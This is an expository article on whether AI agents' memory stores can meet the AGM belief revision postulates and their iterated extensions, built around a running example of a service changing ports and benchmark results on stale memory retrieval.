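# Can the Memory of AI Agents Meet Formal Requirements for Belief Revision?

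## What an agent's memory store is, and where its beliefs lie

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code editor and reading the results. Many agents keep notes between working sessions, and these notes go out of date when, for example, a server moves or a team reverses a decision. Belief revision theory, which logicians and computer scientists have developed since the 1980s, addresses this problem by setting conditions on how a rational store of beliefs should change when new information arrives. Database theory adds ways to record when a fact held and when somebody learned of it. Whether an agent's memory can meet the conditions for belief revision depends partly on engineering, but also on which part of the agent counts as its beliefs, which the theory can usually take for granted.

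### Why an agent needs a memory

A large language model (LLM) on its own retains nothing from one call to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and each later call starts from whatever text the surrounding program supplies. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates the model, a stateless engine that maps a prompt to a response, from the agent, which runs that engine in a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, defines agents more simply as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

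A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window, and a long job outgrows it. Bigger windows only partly help, because models recall details less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. The window also ends with the session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh one. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions the user writes and notes the agent writes for itself.

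An agent's memory store is the set of records that it keeps outside the model's weights and can consult in later sessions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant without a memory store, which on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents that relied on a long context window alone completed roughly 45%.

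### A service changes its port

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and the programs on them, including a billing service that listens for requests on a numbered channel called a port. In March the agent reads a configuration file and stores the sentence "the billing service runs on port 8000". From this it concludes, and also stores, "the health check should call port 8000". A health check is an automatic request that raises an alarm if the service fails to reply. On 1 June an engineer moves the service to port 8080. The agent learns of the move on 10 June, from a message that gives the new port and the date of the move but doesn't mention the health check.

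The March record was true when the agent wrote it, so the message describes a change in the world rather than a mistake in the record. The store was wrong for nine days, and the agent could not have discovered this from the store alone. The conclusion about the health check is now bad advice, although nobody has contradicted it.

### From observation to answer

A memory begins as an observation, here the configuration file. Then comes writing: a call to the model, or ordinary code, decides what to keep and in what words. The store holds the resulting record and may merge, mark or delete records as others come in. Months later somebody asks a question, a retrieval step picks out a few records, and the program places them in the context window, where the model uses them to produce an answer. Du condenses the whole path into two lines:

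*a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

*M*′ = U(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

Here *x* is the current input, *M* the memory, *g* the agent's goals and *a* the action it takes, which may be an answer. R reads from memory. U writes to memory and tidies it, using the feedback *o* and any reward *r* from the action, to produce the updated memory *M*′. The policy π is, in practice, the language model with its prompt.

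In the first line, *M* appears only inside R. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) includes the same restriction in its definition, where memory changes behaviour through what the agent retrieves while the weights stay fixed. A corrected record therefore has no effect on an answer if the search fails to fetch it. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a graph memory, reports an example in which the store contained an update that a fictional user's health had gone from "Excellent" to "Poor". When asked for the latest status, the system left that update out of its top ten records, ranked an older change from "Good" to "Excellent" fourth, and answered "Highly Positive".

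Such an answer looks much like one that comes from a bad note. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that errors in writing to the store and in managing it both surface only when the agent reads from it, and that the output is fluent either way. An agent's answers alone are therefore not enough to tell which condition it has broken.

### Three designs

Surveys often sort memory stores by data structure. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), for instance, divides them into linear, vector and structured stores. What happens to an old record when a new one arrives matters more for belief change, and there are three broad designs for handling this.

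A retrieval-based memory keeps its existing text and adds new text beside it. It finds text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from pieces of text so that texts with related meanings get lists that are close together. Similarity search computes the embedding of the question and returns the records with the nearest embeddings. After 10 June, such a store contains both port sentences. Both name the billing service and its port, so they match the question about equally well, and similarity in meaning doesn't show which came later. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difficulty.

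In a summary-based memory, the model rewrites one note of limited length. The March version might read "billing on 8000, health check likewise". In June the model writes a new version from the old one and the message, but nothing outside the model ensures that it also corrects the health check entry. Du describes a slower danger, summarization drift, in which each round of compression drops a few rare details. After the third round, an instruction such as "never call the production database directly" can be gone.

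A structured memory stores each fact in a fixed form, usually a subject-relation-object triple such as (billing service, port, 8000). The subject and relation make a key, and each key can have only one current value. Triples that share subjects or objects form a graph, with things as nodes and relations as edges. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) surveys the many variants. When a new value arrives for an existing key, the system can overwrite the old record or keep it and mark it as replaced, which is called supersession.

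Production systems usually mix these, according to Du. Du's example is MemGPT, which combines a working area inside the context window with a searchable log of past messages and an archive indexed by embeddings. A fact about one port may then exist in several copies and forms, and correcting one copy does not necessarily update the others.

### Four places to look for a belief

Researchers locate an agent's beliefs in different parts of the system. Du compares the entire memory to a belief state, an internal summary of history that the agent uses in place of a world it cannot observe directly. In the logic of *Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2019), which predates today's agents, long-term memory holds background knowledge, and explicit beliefs are only those the agent has added to short-term memory through inference or perception. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines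 a belief as the assistant's best understanding of one attribute, given the conversation so far. Foster thinks an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved context, summaries and the model's parameters, and leaves open how to revise beliefs held in such a mixture.

These accounts place an agent's beliefs at different points on the path from store to answer, and for testing it is better to distinguish the four points than to choose among them. The first is the whole store, which is every record the agent keeps. The second is the current view, which is the part of the store that counts as true now, without the superseded records. The third is the retrieved context, which is the set of records the program gives the model for one question. The fourth is the answer, including any action the agent takes.

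Suppose the agent has a structured store. On 10 June it adds the new port and marks the March record as superseded, but its search step ignores the marks. On 11 June someone asks for the port. The model receives both records and answers "8000". Two modest requirements are that the beliefs contain no contradiction and that they include the new fact. These are rough versions of conditions that belief revision theory states exactly.

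| Place | Content about the billing port | No contradiction? | Includes the new fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 8000 (marked superseded) and 8080 | Fails, if one ignores the marks | Passes |
| Current view | 8080 | Passes | Passes |
| Retrieved context | 8000 and 8080 | Fails | Passes |
| Answer | 8000 | Passes | Fails |

The answer passes the first test for a poor reason: a single wrong number contradicts nothing.

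Graphiti, an open-source memory that keeps facts as a graph, behaved much like this. Murshed found that it marked 157 of the 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, so a test of the current view alone would have given it a fairly good score. But its default search ignored those marks and ranked the current value first for only 34.7% of the questions. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, that rose to 83.3%, and the accuracy of a model answering from the retrieved records rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The sample was small, at 150 facts, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

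Old records in the whole store are not in themselves a defect. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store that records separately when a fact held and when the system learned it (valid time and transaction time, in database terms), so that the system can report what it believed in the past. For example, on 5 June the service was on port 8080, but the agent's records listed it on 8000. A store that deletes the March record, or keeps only one date for each record, cannot give both facts.

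Even the current view can hold the correct value for one key and still be wrong about what follows from it. In the example, the sentence about the health check stays in the current view, unmarked. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern with a calendar. A user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at 3pm is feasible, but then the user mentions a flight that afternoon. A system can update the user's availability, still accept that the review is feasible, and book it. The paper's benchmark therefore scores the stored states separately from the answers.

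A model can also answer wrongly when retrieval ranks the current record first. Murshed compared two memories that ranked the same record first for all 468 questions, and that record was current in 98.9% of cases. One memory had removed old versions by merging records when writing; the other kept them, so outdated values appeared lower among the five records given to the model. Qwen2.5, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, answered 98.3% of the questions correctly from the first memory and 32.7% from the second. For GLM-4.6 the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. Once each record carried its year, Qwen2.5 scored 98.3% with both memories. The harm from keeping old versions therefore depends a good deal on the model and on whether the records are dated.

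In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a model four statements, including the latest version of a fact, and then replaced an irrelevant statement with the obsolete version, keeping the amount of text constant. The prompt explained that newer statements replace older ones, but across 74 questions the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 100% to 44.6%. The newer Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, fell only to 87.8%. Some of the tendency to give the old answer may come from the models' weights, because the updated facts are invented (the "latest" author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is Thomas Kyd) and the obsolete value is often what the model learned in training.

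That would make the weights a fifth place where beliefs lie, as Foster's list suggests. The weights matter less for an agent's private facts, because a company's internal port number is unlikely to have been in any training data, and nothing the agent reads on 10 June changes the weights.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) traced the errors of three other agent memories, Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, and found that 61–62% of each system's errors occurred after it had retrieved the relevant record. A model can also fail to use a record that has been retrieved. In a second case from *SAGE*, an update to a monthly income of $8,000 was the second record retrieved, but the model answered "unknown".

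An agent's answers can also vary with the kind of query, so a single test is not enough. Chao and colleagues asked each system whether an old fact still held, gave it a request that presupposed the old fact, and gave it an ordinary request that it could carry out well only by using the new fact. The best of the models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the queries. Their cases are hard because no message openly cancels the old fact, but the same inconsistency can arise with the billing service. An agent may reply "8080" when someone asks for the port, and a minute later write a health check that calls 8000.

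### Guarantees, rates and impossibilities

A claim such as "this memory is consistent" is thus incomplete until we specify which of the four places it refers to. For each requirement at each place, we can then ask whether the design guarantees it by construction, meets it only at a rate that has to be measured, or cannot meet it.

A guarantee by construction comes from ordinary code that no model output can bypass, such as a database rule that prevents a key from having two current values. Foster recommends putting an agent's important constraints into a small trusted mechanism outside the model, since nobody can check every course of action the model might generate. Claude Code supplies memory files to the model as context but does not enforce them, and Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. To block an action whatever the model decides,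 the user needs a hook, which is code outside the model that runs before the agent uses a tool.

A requirement that depends on a model's judgement can't be guaranteed, only met at some rate. In Graphiti, the model recognised that a new fact replaced an old one about 88% of the time. A filter in the search code could have guaranteed that searches excluded the facts marked as replaced, but it was missing by default. Guarantees also tend to cover less than they seem to. If the agent files the June message under "billing-svc" instead of "billing service", the database stores two keys with one value each, which satisfies the rule of one value per key but leaves two ports for the same service.

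Some requirements are impossible for any design to meet. No store can be right on 5 June about a move that the agent first hears of on 10 June. A less obvious example comes from the classic theory of belief revision, which describes an agent's beliefs as a belief set, meaning all the sentences the agent is committed to, closed under logical consequence. "The billing service runs on port 8080" implies "the billing service runs on port 8080 or it is raining in Oslo" and infinitely many other sentences, so no finite store can list a belief set. An agent can store a belief base, which is the finite set of sentences it records explicitly. The choice between the two affects how the agent treats its conclusion about the health check, which it derived from the port number. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, notes that the classic theory has no internal means of marking which beliefs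 an agent derived from others, so in a belief set that conclusion has the same standing as the port number.

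## The rationality postulates for one change of belief

The standard conditions on rational belief change come from *On the logic of theory change* (1985) by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM theory its name. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, while Gärdenfors had worked on the link between belief change and "if" sentences. Their conditions, the AGM postulates, cover a single change. They limit what an agent with some existing beliefs may believe after it receives one new sentence.

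The theory represents the agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains all its own logical consequences. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is everything that follows logically from X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with interpreting such a set as the agent's commitments. For an agent's memory, K is everything that follows from the records in the current view, once somebody has translated them into logical sentences.

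### Expansion, contraction and revision

Expansion adds a sentence A and removes nothing:

K + A = Cn(K ∪ {A})

The agent expanded its beliefs in March, when it first read about port 8000. Contraction, written K ÷ A, removes A and enough other beliefs that A no longer follows, and adds nothing. The agent would contract its beliefs if it found out that the configuration file was only a template. Revision, written K ∗ A, adds A and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. The agent needs to revise its beliefs on 10 June.

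The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

To accept "the billing service runs on port 8080", the agent first gives up enough beliefs that "it does not run on port 8080" no longer follows, and then adds the new sentence. The addition is mechanical, so any difficult choice is about which beliefs to give up in the contraction. The Harper identity defines contraction in terms of revision, as K ÷ A = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬A). An agent that gives up A keeps exactly those old beliefs that it would still hold after learning that A is false.

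### The eight postulates

In the table, K is what the agent believes just before it reads the message of 10 June. A is "the billing service runs on port 8080", and B is "an engineer moved it on 1 June", which the same message states.

| Postulate | Formula | In words | In the port example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗A = Cn(K∗A) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. | An agent that believes "8080" and "only one port" is committed to "not 8000". |
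| Success | A ∈ K∗A | The agent believes the new sentence. | The agent believes "8080". |
| Inclusion | K∗A ⊆ K+A | The agent adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new sentence imply together. | If nothing in K conflicts with "8080", the agent may not also conclude that the payroll service moved. |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K∗A = K+A | If the old beliefs do not rule out the new sentence, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. | If K does not rule out "8080", the agent keeps "8000". |
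| Consistency | K∗A is consistent if A is consistent | A coherent message never leaves the agent with a contradiction. | The agent may not believe "8000", "8080" and "only one port" together. |
| Extensionality | If A↔B is a logical truth, then K∗A = K∗B | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. | "On 8080 and not on 8000" has the same effect as "not on 8000 and on 8080". |
| Superexpansion | K∗(A∧B) ⊆ (K∗A)+B | Revising by two facts at once gives no more than revising by one and adding the other. | The port and the date together yield nothing that the port first and the date second would not. |
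| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K∗A, then (K∗A)+B ⊆ K∗(A∧B) | It also gives no less, unless the beliefs after the first step rule out the second fact. | The agent loses nothing by reading both facts in one message. |

The first six are the basic postulates, and the last two are supplementary. Extensionality concerns logical equivalence, so it applies to "billing moved to 8080" and "billing now listens on 8080" only if someone has already decided that they translate into the same formula.

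When the old beliefs conflict with the new sentence, the basic postulates require little. K + A is then inconsistent, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so Inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity doesn't apply. An agent could respond to the message by forgetting everything it knew and keeping only "8080" and its consequences. Wassermann (2010) points out in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics* that such an operator satisfies the AGM postulates for revision, although nobody would want it, so passing all eight tests doesn't show that a memory is useful.

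### Two ports conflict only under a rule

"The billing service runs on port 8000" and "the billing service runs on port 8080" are logically compatible, even though they look contradictory. Like "Ana speaks Spanish" and "Ana speaks Dutch", neither implies the negation of the other. If the store contains only the first statement, "not 8080" isn't among its consequences, so the condition of Vacuity holds and the store must keep both ports when the second is added.

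The conflict appears when the store also contains a rule:

If service *s* runs on port *x* and service *s* runs on port *y*, then *x* = *y*.

Since 8000 and 8080 are different numbers, the rule and the March record together imply "not 8080". Human readers assume the rule without noticing. They also know that the two values differ, which is obvious for numbers but less so for names, because "the owner is Bob" and "the owner is Robert" may refer to the same person.

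A retrieval-based memory that stores the June message beside the March record therefore breaks no postulate, as long as its beliefs do not include the rule that a service has one port. Even if the language model has learned that this is normally so, ordinary code cannot apply the rule to the records while it exists only in the model's weights. A designer who wants the store to detect the clash has to state the rule separately for each relation, because the same rule applied to languages would delete the fact that Ana speaks Spanish. The rule can be wrong even for ports, since some services listen on two, for instance during a migration.

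### Why a store is a belief base

An agent's store is a finite list of records, and the agent changes its beliefs by editing the list. The store is therefore a belief base, S, and its consequences, Cn(S), form a belief set. The logician Sven Ove Hansson developed the theory of belief bases from 1991. In his theory, each sentence in the base is held independently of the others, while a belief that only follows from the base is dropped when the base no longer implies it.

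Two bases can have the same consequences and still change differently in response to the same new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people's beliefs about a vote in parliament, and the same can happen with the health check. Two stores both contain "billing runs on 8000". The first also contains "the health check should call 8000", and the second also contains "the health check should call 8000 exactly when billing runs there". The two stores imply the same sentences, so their belief sets are identical. If each agent then learns that billing no longer runs on 8000, the first store still contains "the health check should call 8000", but the second now implies that the health check should not call 8000. The results differ because the agents wrote their conclusions down differently.

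Bases also cope better with contradictions. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, and an agent that reaches it has lost all trace of what it believed before. A store with "8000", "8080" and the one-port rule is inconsistent too, but the three records are still there to choose from. Revision of a base can accordingly run in either order. Internal revision follows the Levi identity and removes first. External revision adds first and then repairs:

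S ∗ A = (S ∪ {A}) ÷ ¬A

A system that writes the new record before marking the old one follows this second order, and it holds both records between the two steps.

### Building an operator

The postulates constrain the result of a change but do not specify how to compute it. The 1985 paper's construction starts from maximal subsets. For a set of beliefs X and a sentence A to be given up, the remainder set X⊥A contains every subset of X that does not imply A but would imply it if any omitted sentence of X were put back. Each of these subsets, called a remainder, is a way to give up A while losing as little of X as possible.

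Suppose the store contains three records:

- The billing service runs on port 8000.
- A service runs on only one port.
- The company keeps its logs for 30 days.

To add "8080" without contradiction, the agent must give up "not 8080". No single record implies that sentence, but the first two together do, so the agent must remove one of them. The two remainders are the port record with the log record, and the rule with the log record.

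A selection function γ picks the remainders most worth keeping. It must pick at least one if there are any. Partial meet contraction then keeps whatever all the selected remainders have in common:

X ÷ A = ⋂ γ(X⊥A)

If A is a logical truth, every subset of X implies it, so no remainder exists and X doesn't change. In the example, the function has three options.

| Remainders selected | Records kept | Beliefs after adding "8080" |
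|---|---|---|
| The one with the rule | Rule, logs | Billing runs on 8080 and not on 8000 |
| The one with the port | Port 8000, logs | Billing runs on both ports, and the rule is gone |
| Both | Logs | Billing runs on 8080, with no view on 8000 and no rule |

All three results satisfy the basic revision postulates. Most people would choose the first, but for a reason outside logic. Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws would usually outrank single facts, and the one-port rule would outrank the port number. Someone still has to supply the ordering, and *From Doyle to AGM* notes that the theory offers little guidance on how to get one from users or data.

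The number of remainders selected matters a lot for belief sets. Maxichoice contraction always selects exactly one. Revision based on it leaves the agent with an opinion on every question after any conflict, so learning the new port would also settle whether it is raining in Oslo. Full meet contraction always selects all the remainders, which gives the forgetful agent that keeps only "8080" and its consequences. The extremes have milder effects on a belief base. In the last row of the table, the agent lost the rule it could have kept but retained the log record.

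The 1985 paper also proved a representation theorem, which states that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction. Likewise, an operation satisfies the six basic revision postulates if and only if it can be built from a partial meet contraction by the Levi identity. If the selection function also follows a transitive preference among remainders, the two supplementary postulates hold as well, and the converse is also true. These results make the postulates usable as a test, since no selection function could have produced changes to a belief set that violate one of the basic six.

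### Recovery, and what replaces it for a store

Five of the six contraction postulates resemble those for revision. The result is closed under consequence, it no longer contains A (unless A is a logical truth), it adds nothing, it changes nothing if A was not believed, and equivalent sentences have the same effect. The sixth, Recovery, limits the loss:

K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A

If the agent gives up A and later adds it back, it must regain every belief it had at the start.

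Hansson's best-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter. A friend explains that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that she had a child, along with the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. Then a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this is the novel. The original belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows trivially from "she had a son". Recovery requires this conditional to survive the contraction, so learning that she had a child restores the belief that she had a son.

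An agent's memory could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent learns that the March file was a template and gives up the belief that billing accepts network requests at all. If it later hears that billing does accept them on some port, then under Recovery the belief "port 8000" would return. A belief base avoids this because it contains such leftover conditionals only if somebody recorded them.

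For bases, Hansson replaced Recovery with a condition on each deleted record. Rocha and Wassermann, in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, a 2026 review of contraction postulates, give two versions. Relevance is the stricter:

If *q* ∈ S and *q* ∉ S÷A, then there is a set S′ with S÷A ⊆ S′ ⊆ S such that A ∉ Cn(S′) but A ∈ Cn(S′ ∪ {*q*}).

In words, the store may delete a record only if some set S′, made up of the surviving records and possibly other deleted ones, doesn't imply A but would if the record were added. Core-Retainment drops the requirement that S′ contain the surviving records, so the record need only help some part of the old store imply A.

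When records overlap, Relevance forbids some deletions that Core-Retainment allows. For example, a store might contain "billing runs on 8000", "billing runs on 8000 or 8001", and a rule that running on either port excludes 8080. To give up "not 8080", Core-Retainment allows the store to delete the first record and the rule and keep the second record. Relevance forbids this because the first record does not imply "not 8080" without the rule, and if the rule were restored, the second record would be enough to imply it. Core-Retainment suits a method called kernel contraction, which finds each minimal group of records that implies A and deletes at least one member of every group. Relevance, together with Success, Inclusion and a condition called Uniformity, exactly characterises partial meet contraction on bases. Uniformity requires the same result for two sentences whenever the same subsets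 of the store imply them.

Either condition rules out the forgetful agent. The record about logs plays no part in implying "not 8080", so the store must keep it. For the same reason, Hansson's postulates also require the store to keep the bad advice "the health check should call port 8000" if the agent recorded it as a separate sentence, with no rule connecting it to the port. This problem comes from how the agent recorded the conclusion, and a postulate for contraction cannot fix that afterwards.

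### What revision costs

The usual benchmark for computational difficulty is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a propositional formula true. It is NP-complete, and the best programs for it still take exponential time in the worst case. Revision is generally harder. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) reports a 1992 result by Eiter and Gottlob that, for standard approaches in propositional logic, deciding whether a given sentence follows from the revised beliefs is Π₂ᴾ-complete, one level further up the hierarchy of complexity classes. Roughly speaking, no fast way to solve this problem is known, even with a program that could settle any satisfiability question instantly.

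The difficulty of computing a revision depends on the operator. Dalal's operator keeps the cases in which the new sentence is true and the fewest atomic sentences change their truth value. The problem is Θ₂ᴾ-complete for this operator, so a fast algorithm that makes a small number of satisfiability checks could solve it. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) shows that the problem gets no easier when every clause has at most two parts and at most one of them is unnegated. "Not 8000 or not 8080" has this form. For Satoh's operator, the general problem is Π₂ᴾ-complete. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a polynomial number of satisfiability checks is enough for sequences of different operators. *From Doyle to AGM* gives co-NP-complete as the general complexity, which is lower than several of these results.

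*A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* finds that belief revision falls to a lower level of complexity if the agent settles on one acceptable outcome instead of reasoning about all of them. Designers can also simplify the problem by allowing only one value per key, so that finding a conflict takes only a lookup. All these results describe the worst case, and a few hundred simple records may never require that much computation. The results also assume that the notes are already formulas, so they leave out the computation a language model needs to read them.

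### Logics in which the theory breaks down

The AGM theory assumes a logic at least as strong as classical propositional logic. Many knowledge stores use something weaker or differently shaped, such as a description logic, a language for stating how classes and relations fit together. OWL, the standard ontology language of the Web, builds on these. Flouris, Plexousakis and Antoniou (2005), in *On Applying the AGM Theory to DLs and OWL*, asked which logics allow any contraction that satisfies all six basic postulates. They restated the postulates so that an agent can contract by a set of sentences, and gave an exact condition. For all sets K and X with Cn(∅) ⊂ Cn(X) ⊂ Cn(K), there must be a set Z such that

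Cn(Z) ⊂ Cn(K) and Cn(X ∪ Z) = Cn(K).

For any part X of the agent's beliefs, there must be another part Z that doesn't include all of them but restores them all when X is added back. Recovery imposes this condition because Z is what would remain after the agent gave up X.

OWL does not meet this condition. Suppose a store contains one axiom, "every primary port of a service is a port of that service". Many weaker statements follow from it, such as "anything with a primary port has a port", but in OWL DL and OWL Lite, two of the language's three versions, these statements together don't imply the axiom. If the agent gives up this set of weaker statements, it has to drop the axiom too, and whatever remains already belongs to the set. Adding the set back then restores the weaker statements but not the axiom, so no contraction in these two versions can satisfy all six postulates. The third version,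 OWL Full, fails because of a command that imports other ontologies.

Flouris and colleagues point out, however, that every logic in their framework admits a contraction that satisfies the five postulates other than Recovery, which was already in doubt. Wassermann reports that later work replaced Recovery with Relevance. The new set of postulates can be satisfied in all these logics, and in classical logic it is equivalent to the original set.

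Revision has a separate difficulty, because the Levi identity needs the negation of A, which many description logics can't express. A plain table of subject-relation-object triples can't express "not port 8080" either. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran avoid negation in *General Belief Revision* by defining revision directly from a plausibility ranking of possible situations. Their method works in almost any system with sentences and situations that make them true, though it needs one postulate beyond the original eight. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2019) also extend the theory beyond its original assumptions in *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic*. A simpler option for a belief base is to add the new record first and then remove enough to clear the contradiction, which doesn't require writing a negation.

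### Objections to the postulates as a standard

Real agents often break the postulates, and critics have collected many examples. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, replies that AGM describes rational revision, so the examples only show irrational revisions. This is partly right, since a memory system that violates Consistency doesn't refute the postulate. But it doesn't answer the Cleopatra example, in which the person who breaks the postulate is behaving sensibly.

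Friedman and Halpern make a deeper criticism in *Belief Revision*. The old beliefs K and the new sentence A don't determine the result of a revision, although the notation K ∗ A suggests that they do. Suppose two agents both believe *p* and *q*, then learn that at least one of these sentences is false. The agent that was surer of *p* keeps *p*, and the other keeps *q*. An AGM theorist can answer that the operator ∗ contains the missing information about how strongly the agent holds each belief. Friedman and Halpern accept this, but add that these strengths may change once the agent has learned something, so there is no reason to expect the same operator to be right the next time. A memory store that records only sentences therefore lacks information that revision needs, such as dates, sources or priorities.

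They also complain more broadly that theorists list plausible postulates without saying what situation they have in mind. Success, for instance, makes much more sense if the agent has already decided to accept A than if it has only read A. They argue that even postulates described as "beyond controversy" fail once an agent has beliefs about its own beliefs. AI agents do record such beliefs. If a store contains the note "no port on record for the search service" and the agent then learns that the search service uses port 9200, the two sentences don't logically conflict, so Vacuity preserves the note even though it has just become false. Camargo concedes that traditional AGM doesn't deal with information that the revision itself makes true. The practical answer is to compute such notes when someone asks instead of storing them.

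Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a minimal change. Rocha and Wassermann conclude that no single postulate captures it in every setting, and that the choice depends on the representation, the logic and the task. The claim that a memory "satisfies AGM" is therefore too vague to check. For a store of separate records, it is better to check whether the new record is in the current view, whether that view is consistent with its stated rules, and whether every removed record contributed to the conflict.

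Friedman and Halpern note that the AGM postulates rest on the assumption that the world does not change while the agent learns about it. The port example does not meet this assumption, because the March record was true until an engineer moved the service.

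## Repeated changes, changing facts and doubtful sources

An agent may revise its memory hundreds of times a year, but the AGM postulates don't specify how each revision should affect the next. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that the original theory also assumes that new evidence is more reliable than old beliefs. An agent that keeps its memory for months can't safely assume this, or that the world will stay the same.

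### Why the current view is not enough

Suppose two agents both accept the one-port rule, but one believes that billing runs on 8000 and the other that it runs on 9000. Both read "billing runs on 8080" and revise, so they now have the same beliefs. Then both learn that the message was about a different service and that billing does not run on 8080. Each agent should presumably go back to the port it started with. A procedure that uses only an agent's present beliefs cannot do this, because it would give both agents the same result.

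The agents lost a conditional belief, such as "if it isn't 8080, it's 8000". Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect such beliefs over a sequence of observations, and proposed four more. Their postulates apply to a belief state Ψ, which contains the agent's beliefs and whatever determines its conditional beliefs. Below, A is the first input and B the second, ⊢ means "implies", and ≡ means that two states contain the same beliefs.

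| Postulate | Formula | In words | In the port example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B ⊢ A, then (Ψ∗A)∗B ≡ Ψ∗B | A vaguer input makes no difference once a more precise one arrives. | "A port above 8050" and then "port 8080" has the same effect as "port 8080" alone. |
| C2 | If B ⊢ ¬A, then (Ψ∗A)∗B ≡ Ψ∗B | An input makes no difference once a later one contradicts it. | "8080" and then "not 8080" has the same effect as "not 8080" alone. |
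| C3 | If Ψ∗B ⊢ A, then (Ψ∗A)∗B ⊢ A | If B alone would lead the agent to believe A, it still believes A when it learned A first. | An agent that would infer the move from an edited file still believes in the move if it heard of the move before the edit. |
| C4 | If Ψ∗B ⊬ ¬A, then (Ψ∗A)∗B ⊬ ¬A | If B alone would not lead the agent to reject A, it doesn't do so after A. | If the edited file wouldn't rule out the move, it doesn't rule it out after a report of the move. |

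Any store that overwrites records violates C2 when it receives "8080" and then "not 8080". The old beliefs already implied "not 8080", so the denial alone would have changed nothing, and C2 requires the agent to end up with 8000 again. But the store deleted the 8000 record when "8080" came in, so it now has no port. The forgetful agent, which keeps only the new sentence, also loses the record about the logs. Jin and Thielscher prove that this agent satisfies C1, C3 and C4, so of the four postulates only C2 excludes it.

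### The ranking behind the postulates

A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, with every atomic sentence either true or false. The theory assumes that the agent ranks all these worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and that its beliefs are whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. Revision by A then selects the most plausible worlds in which A is true:

worlds(Ψ∗A) = min(worlds(A), ≤Ψ)

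Darwiche and Pearl proved that an operator satisfies the AGM postulates, restated for belief states, exactly when some such ranking generates it. The formula fixes which worlds come first after the revision but not the order of the rest, and that order determines how the agent will respond to the next input. C1 preserves the order among worlds where A is true, and C2 does the same for worlds where A is false. C3 and C4 compare a world where A is true with one where it is false. If the first ranked ahead before the revision, C3 keeps it ahead, and if it ranked at least level, C4 keeps it at least level.

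This still leaves a lot of freedom. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that appears to be a bird, notices that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) compares operators by how much weight they give a new belief, and three of them rank the possibilities differently after the observation that the animal is red.

| Operator | What moves up | Ranking after "red", most plausible first | Colour after "not a bird" |
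|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Only the most plausible red worlds | Red bird; other bird; red and other non-birds tied | No view |
| Restrained | The most plausible red worlds, and red wins any tie elsewhere | Red bird; other bird; red non-bird; other non-bird | Red |
| Lexicographic | All red worlds, above all others | Red bird; red non-bird; other bird; other non-bird | Red |

All three satisfy C1 to C4, yet natural revision forgets the colour, which has nothing to do with whether the animal is a bird. An agent that worked this way could lose the payroll service's port, learned yesterday, because somebody corrected the billing port today. Jin and Thielscher exclude this with a postulate of Independence:

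If Ψ∗¬B ⊬ ¬A, then (Ψ∗A)∗¬B ⊢ A.

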